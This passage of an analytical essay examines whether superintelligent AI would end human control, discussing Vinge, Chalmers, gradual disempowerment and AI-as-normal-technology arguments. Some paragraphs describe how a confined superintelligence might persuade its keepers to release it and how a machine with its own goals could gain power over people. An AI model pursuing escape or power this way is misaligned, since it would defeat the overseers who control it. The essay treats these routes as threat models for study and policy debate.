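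A stronger objection is that the experiments mostly tested one rather poor way of working together. In over 95 percent of the cases, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn, for example by not telling them whether they had been right. Experiments that did tell them had somewhat better team results, though the evidence is tentative.

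Newer AI systems haven't removed the problem. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using almost entirely different studies. They had AI agents find and read the papers, and checked small samples themselves. Across 420 papers and 1,955 effects, teams again did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of the effects included a test of the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a *g* of −0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation between studies and may have other causes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the AI systems in it are probably well behind the best ones of 2026.

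If the pattern in the table holds as AI improves, AI will do more and more tasks better alone, and adding a person will usually make the result worse. Dividing the work helps only while people do some part of it better. After that, people would stay involved because they wanted to or because the law required it, not because they improved the result.

Faster machines make it harder to keep people in the team, even when they do their part well. Suppose a project needs one hour from a person and nine from a machine, and the machine becomes a thousand times faster. Its part now takes about half a minute, so the person's hour is nearly all of the project's time. If the machine could also do her part a thousand times faster than she does, the project would finish about 100 times sooner without her.

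Brain implants might let people keep up with machines for a while. Chalmers expects any enhancement that keeps a biological core to be limited by that core's speed, and perhaps by the brain's architecture as well. He therefore thinks such enhancement would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, after which people would either replace the biological core or design entirely new systems.

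## Whether superior intelligence would end human direction of events

If machines become superintelligent, humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings, but they might still direct events. Vinge thought humans wouldn't, arguing from an analogy with animals.

### The rabbit argument

Good hoped that people could use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool. Vinge replied that they had as little chance of this as rabbits, robins or chimpanzees have of using us. For the comparison to hold, three things must be true of the machine:

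1. It has goals that conflict with what people want from it.
2. It has the opportunity to act on those goals.
3. It can turn its intelligence into enough power to prevail over people who resist.

Rabbits didn't design humans, choose what humans would care about or test the first humans in confinement. People can at least try to do all three with machines. More intelligent beings also sometimes serve less intelligent ones. Parents, for example, get up at night to look after a baby because they care about it.

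Whether a superintelligence would care about people depends partly on whether reason determines values, which philosophers have long disputed. David Hume held that it doesn't, in which case a very intelligent mind could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume's view, on which a machine could endanger people without being hostile to them. He thinks that if a machine valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, people couldn't expect to survive in the long run.

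Neither view leads directly to Vinge's conclusion. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could want only to carry out human instructions, and the difficulty is building it. If Kant was right, the machine would probably be kind, but it might overrule people whenever they were wrong, and humans would then no longer direct events.

Getting a machine's goals right once may not be enough. Chalmers notes that in a crisis a machine might have to build a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful machine with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

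Vinge remembered Good suggesting a more hopeful idea, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He couldn't find the source. In an intelligence explosion, every machine except the last has a more intelligent successor, so nearly all of them might benefit if they all followed this rule. But the last machine would gain nothing by following it. The machine before it could foresee this and so would have no reason to follow the rule either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier machine, back to the first. Vinge admitted that the payoff was hard to state and that most of his friends didn't believe in the idea.

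Vinge could conceive of an obedient superintelligence. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free, and he called the dream wonderful. He rejected it because he expected competition to favor machines without the restraints that ensure obedience. This expectation is about how people behave, and the comparison with rabbits doesn't support it.

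The machine's opportunity to act depends on how well people can confine it. Chalmers describes an ideal "leakproof singularity", in which designers build the first advanced systems inside a simulated world and study them there. But a machine that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers might persuade them to release it, by promising to cure diseases or by using what it had learned about their psychology. To prevent this, designers would have to keep it from learning about people, even from their writing. Today's language models don't meet this condition, because they learn from human text. Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, but that confinement might work for a while on weaker systems. People therefore have their best chance of controlling the outcome before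 any machine is far more intelligent than they are.

### Predicting a stronger mind

Vinge also wrote that attempts to extrapolate beyond superintelligence led to "the unknowable". Some loss of foresight is inevitable, because only someone about as intelligent as a superintelligence could predict everything it would do.

Chess suggests that people might still be able to predict some things about a superior intelligence. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could do that would play as well as the grandmaster. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with Kasparov as his example. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points below an opponent should expect to score about one point in a hundred games, which can be calculated without predicting any moves.

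The beginner can make this prediction because he knows the grandmaster is trying to win. If the grandmaster secretly wanted to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, the beginner could predict neither the moves nor the result. How much people could predict about a superintelligence therefore depends largely on how well they knew its goals. Even if they knew its goals, they might not be able to predict the outcomes that mattered most to people, just as someone who knows White will win doesn't know which black pawns will survive.

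Complete ignorance of the future wouldn't support Vinge's conclusion either, because it would include not knowing whether humans would still be in charge after superintelligence.

Unpredictable consequences are also too common to mark the end of the human era. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to describe the world of 2026. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The systems he considered were far short of superintelligence, and the hard part was predicting how people would respond to them.

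### Tools, institutions and slow adoption

A stronger chess player wins because skill is almost the only thing that counts. Many critics object that the rest of life isn't like chess, and that intelligence isn't the same as power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under their control. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish AI methods, the applications developers build with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which moves at its own pace. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan illustrates this sequence with language models. Developers built them into code editors, which individuals then used to make simple apps.

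In the later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so people have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. Many limits on a machine's power also lie outside the machine, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

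They also argue that AI should be compared with people using tools rather than with unaided brains. People owe their abilities to their tools, so better AI often makes people more capable too. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, forecasting differs from chess because no amount of computation removes all the uncertainty, and good human teams are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

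The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is little reason to think people are near the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the skill comes from training, data and tools, not from biology. Their reply answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that teams with simple software are close to the limit.

Slow adoption would mainly delay AI's effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could break with earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* expects the profit motive and US-China rivalry to speed up adoption. A thirty-year delay would matter a great deal to people alive today, but it wouldn't determine whether humans were still in charge afterward.

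Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what comes after the period they describe. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so anyone who accepts that it will exist rejects one of their premises. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### A society of minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), members of a research team at Google, doubt that a single superior mind will emerge to take control. They argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger groups of primates, language, and later writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how those accounts affected the whole economy,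 but the system he worked in was more intelligent than he was.

Evans and colleagues see something similar inside language models. They report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason by simulating a debate between several points of view, and that this accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Rewarding the models for correct answers was enough to produce this behavior, without training them to debate. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to resemble a growing city, in which eight billion people interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

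They propose to govern this society the way the US Constitution governs the branches of government, by having its parts check each other's power. A labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, for example. They say humans will remain in the loop, but give little reason to think humans will be in control. Eight trillion agents would amount to a thousand for each person, and someone who spent eight hours a day supervising a thousand agents would have less than half a minute for each. Other machines would therefore do most of the checking, and it would protect people only if enough of those machines were reliable and acted in people's interests.

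The scribe also fits their argument poorly, because he had a job in the Sumerian economy but didn't direct it. People could end up in much the same position among trillions of agents.

If there are many machines with different goals, some of them might protect people from the others, which makes Vinge's conclusion less certain. But humans are also numerous and often quarrel with one another, and this hasn't given less intelligent animals, such as rabbits, control of events.

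### How intelligence could become power

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize writers who treat human-level AI as something that will dissolve human institutions. Those institutions would probably survive, but humans could still lose direction of events if a machine were able to run them.

People already give authority to those who make better decisions, and machines could have several advantages in earning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that AI systems don't get tired and that companies can copy them for the cost of the computing. Suppose a company has one system that manages supply chains slightly better than the best human manager. With enough computers, it could run 10,000 copies the next day, whereas training 10,000 equally good people would take years. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist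 on close human oversight to lose out to those that don't.

A machine with its own goals could use the same advantages. It could earn money and pay people to act for it, make plans too long and detailed for its opponents to follow, or wait until people depended on it. Intelligence is not the same as power, but a machine with enough intelligence could usually find a way to gain power.

This conversion could still fail, because a large enough head start can outweigh a difference in skill. A grandmaster who begins without a queen can lose to a competent club player. People begin with the factories, the power stations and the armies. These advantages may be enough to restrain a moderately superior machine, as long as people don't hand them over. It's harder to be confident that they would restrain a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

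### Choosing not to build it

People could also avoid a contest for control by not building superintelligence. The human era would then continue even though superintelligence was possible, and the decision not to build it would be what Chalmers calls a defeater.

Vinge thought competition made such restraint futile, but he also wrote that people are the "initiators", free to set the initial conditions, and that small actions can have very large effects. Chalmers suggests a slower route, a "cautious intelligence explosion". Designers would give each generation of machines a strong aversion to creating the next, so that people could study each one before deciding whether to continue.

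The leading AI companies have accepted some restraint in principle. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In May 2024, their companies and several others agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance.

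Some evidence also supports Vinge's view. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Trump administration has also generally opposed rules that might slow AI development.

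The Seoul promises also apply only to models whose risks a company can't control. Preventing superintelligence would require every capable company and government to refrain from building it indefinitely. If an agreement to do so had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. The annual risk could fall as people got better at enforcing the agreement, but it could also rise as computing got cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider prevention the wrong approach, since they think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

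### Losing control without an explosion

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route to a post-human era from Vinge's. They argue that people could lose their influence even if AI improved gradually and no machine ever tried to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. Companies, for instance, need people to make things and to buy them. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

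If machines did most of the work more cheaply, workers would no longer receive most of the income. Strikes would lose their force and consumers would have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws might make them richer still. People might also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines harder to do without.

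Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose human-directed activity starts at 100 units and grows by 2 percent a year, while AI-directed activity starts at 1 unit and grows by 20 percent. After 30 years, people would direct 181 units, or 43 percent of the economy. After 50 years, they would direct 269 units, but less than 3 percent of the economy. In the absolute case, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

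One objection is that people could own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people well off, but they doubt that it would preserve their influence. The history of oil wealth gives some support to both sides. Several governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state no longer depends much on its citizens' work. However, intelligent machines might make decisions and replace the officials who manage them, which oil can't do.

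Another weakness of the gradual scenarios is that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, as the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If AI stopped improving while people still did an essential tenth of the work, those people would have considerable bargaining power.

It's also debatable whether this route avoids superintelligence. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion or any single machine far above the human level, but millions of machines that outperform people at nearly every job might together count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case that people could lose control of events without sudden gains in machine ability than that they could lose it without greater-than-human ability.

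Kulveit and colleagues already assume that change is gradual, so slow adoption does not answer their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change to give people many opportunities to shape the outcome, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people towards giving up control at each one. We could find out who is right by watching whether companies and governments keep humans in charge when doing so costs them money.

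### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers thinks there are four possibilities for people in a world with greater-than-human machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. The table shows which of these would bring a post-human era under each meaning of the term.

| Option | Humans are no longer the most intelligent beings | Humans no longer direct events | Humans have died out or very different descendants have replaced them |
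|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | Yes | Yes, except perhaps in their own world | No |
| Inferiority | Yes | Probably | No |
| Integration | Only if enhanced people don't count as human | Only if enhanced people don't count as human | Depends on how much they change |

None of the options determines whether people today could understand the result, which was the remaining meaning of the term.

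Isolation would mean that people and machines had little or no contact, perhaps because one group lived in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this, because they would be cutting themselves off from progress elsewhere. People might govern themselves, but probably only as long as the machines left them alone.

In the outcome Chalmers calls inferiority, people would share a world with machines as the lesser beings. He thinks this might be unworkable because the machines would be so much faster, and that it could make human lives much less significant. He finds it more attractive if the machines value human happiness above everything else.

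His list doesn't separately include Good's hope that less intelligent humans might stay in charge of more intelligent machines. The idea is coherent, since people often take orders from someone less clever than they are, but the machines' speed would make such control difficult. For a machine that thought a million times faster than a person, waiting one minute for human approval would be like waiting nearly two years. Anyone who let the machine act without approval would have a large advantage.

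Chalmers prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. They might enhance their brains, or have them emulated and then enhance the emulations. Whether someone would survive this process depends on difficult questions about personal identity. People who couldn't afford it or didn't want it would be left in a position of inferiority, living among far more intelligent beings.
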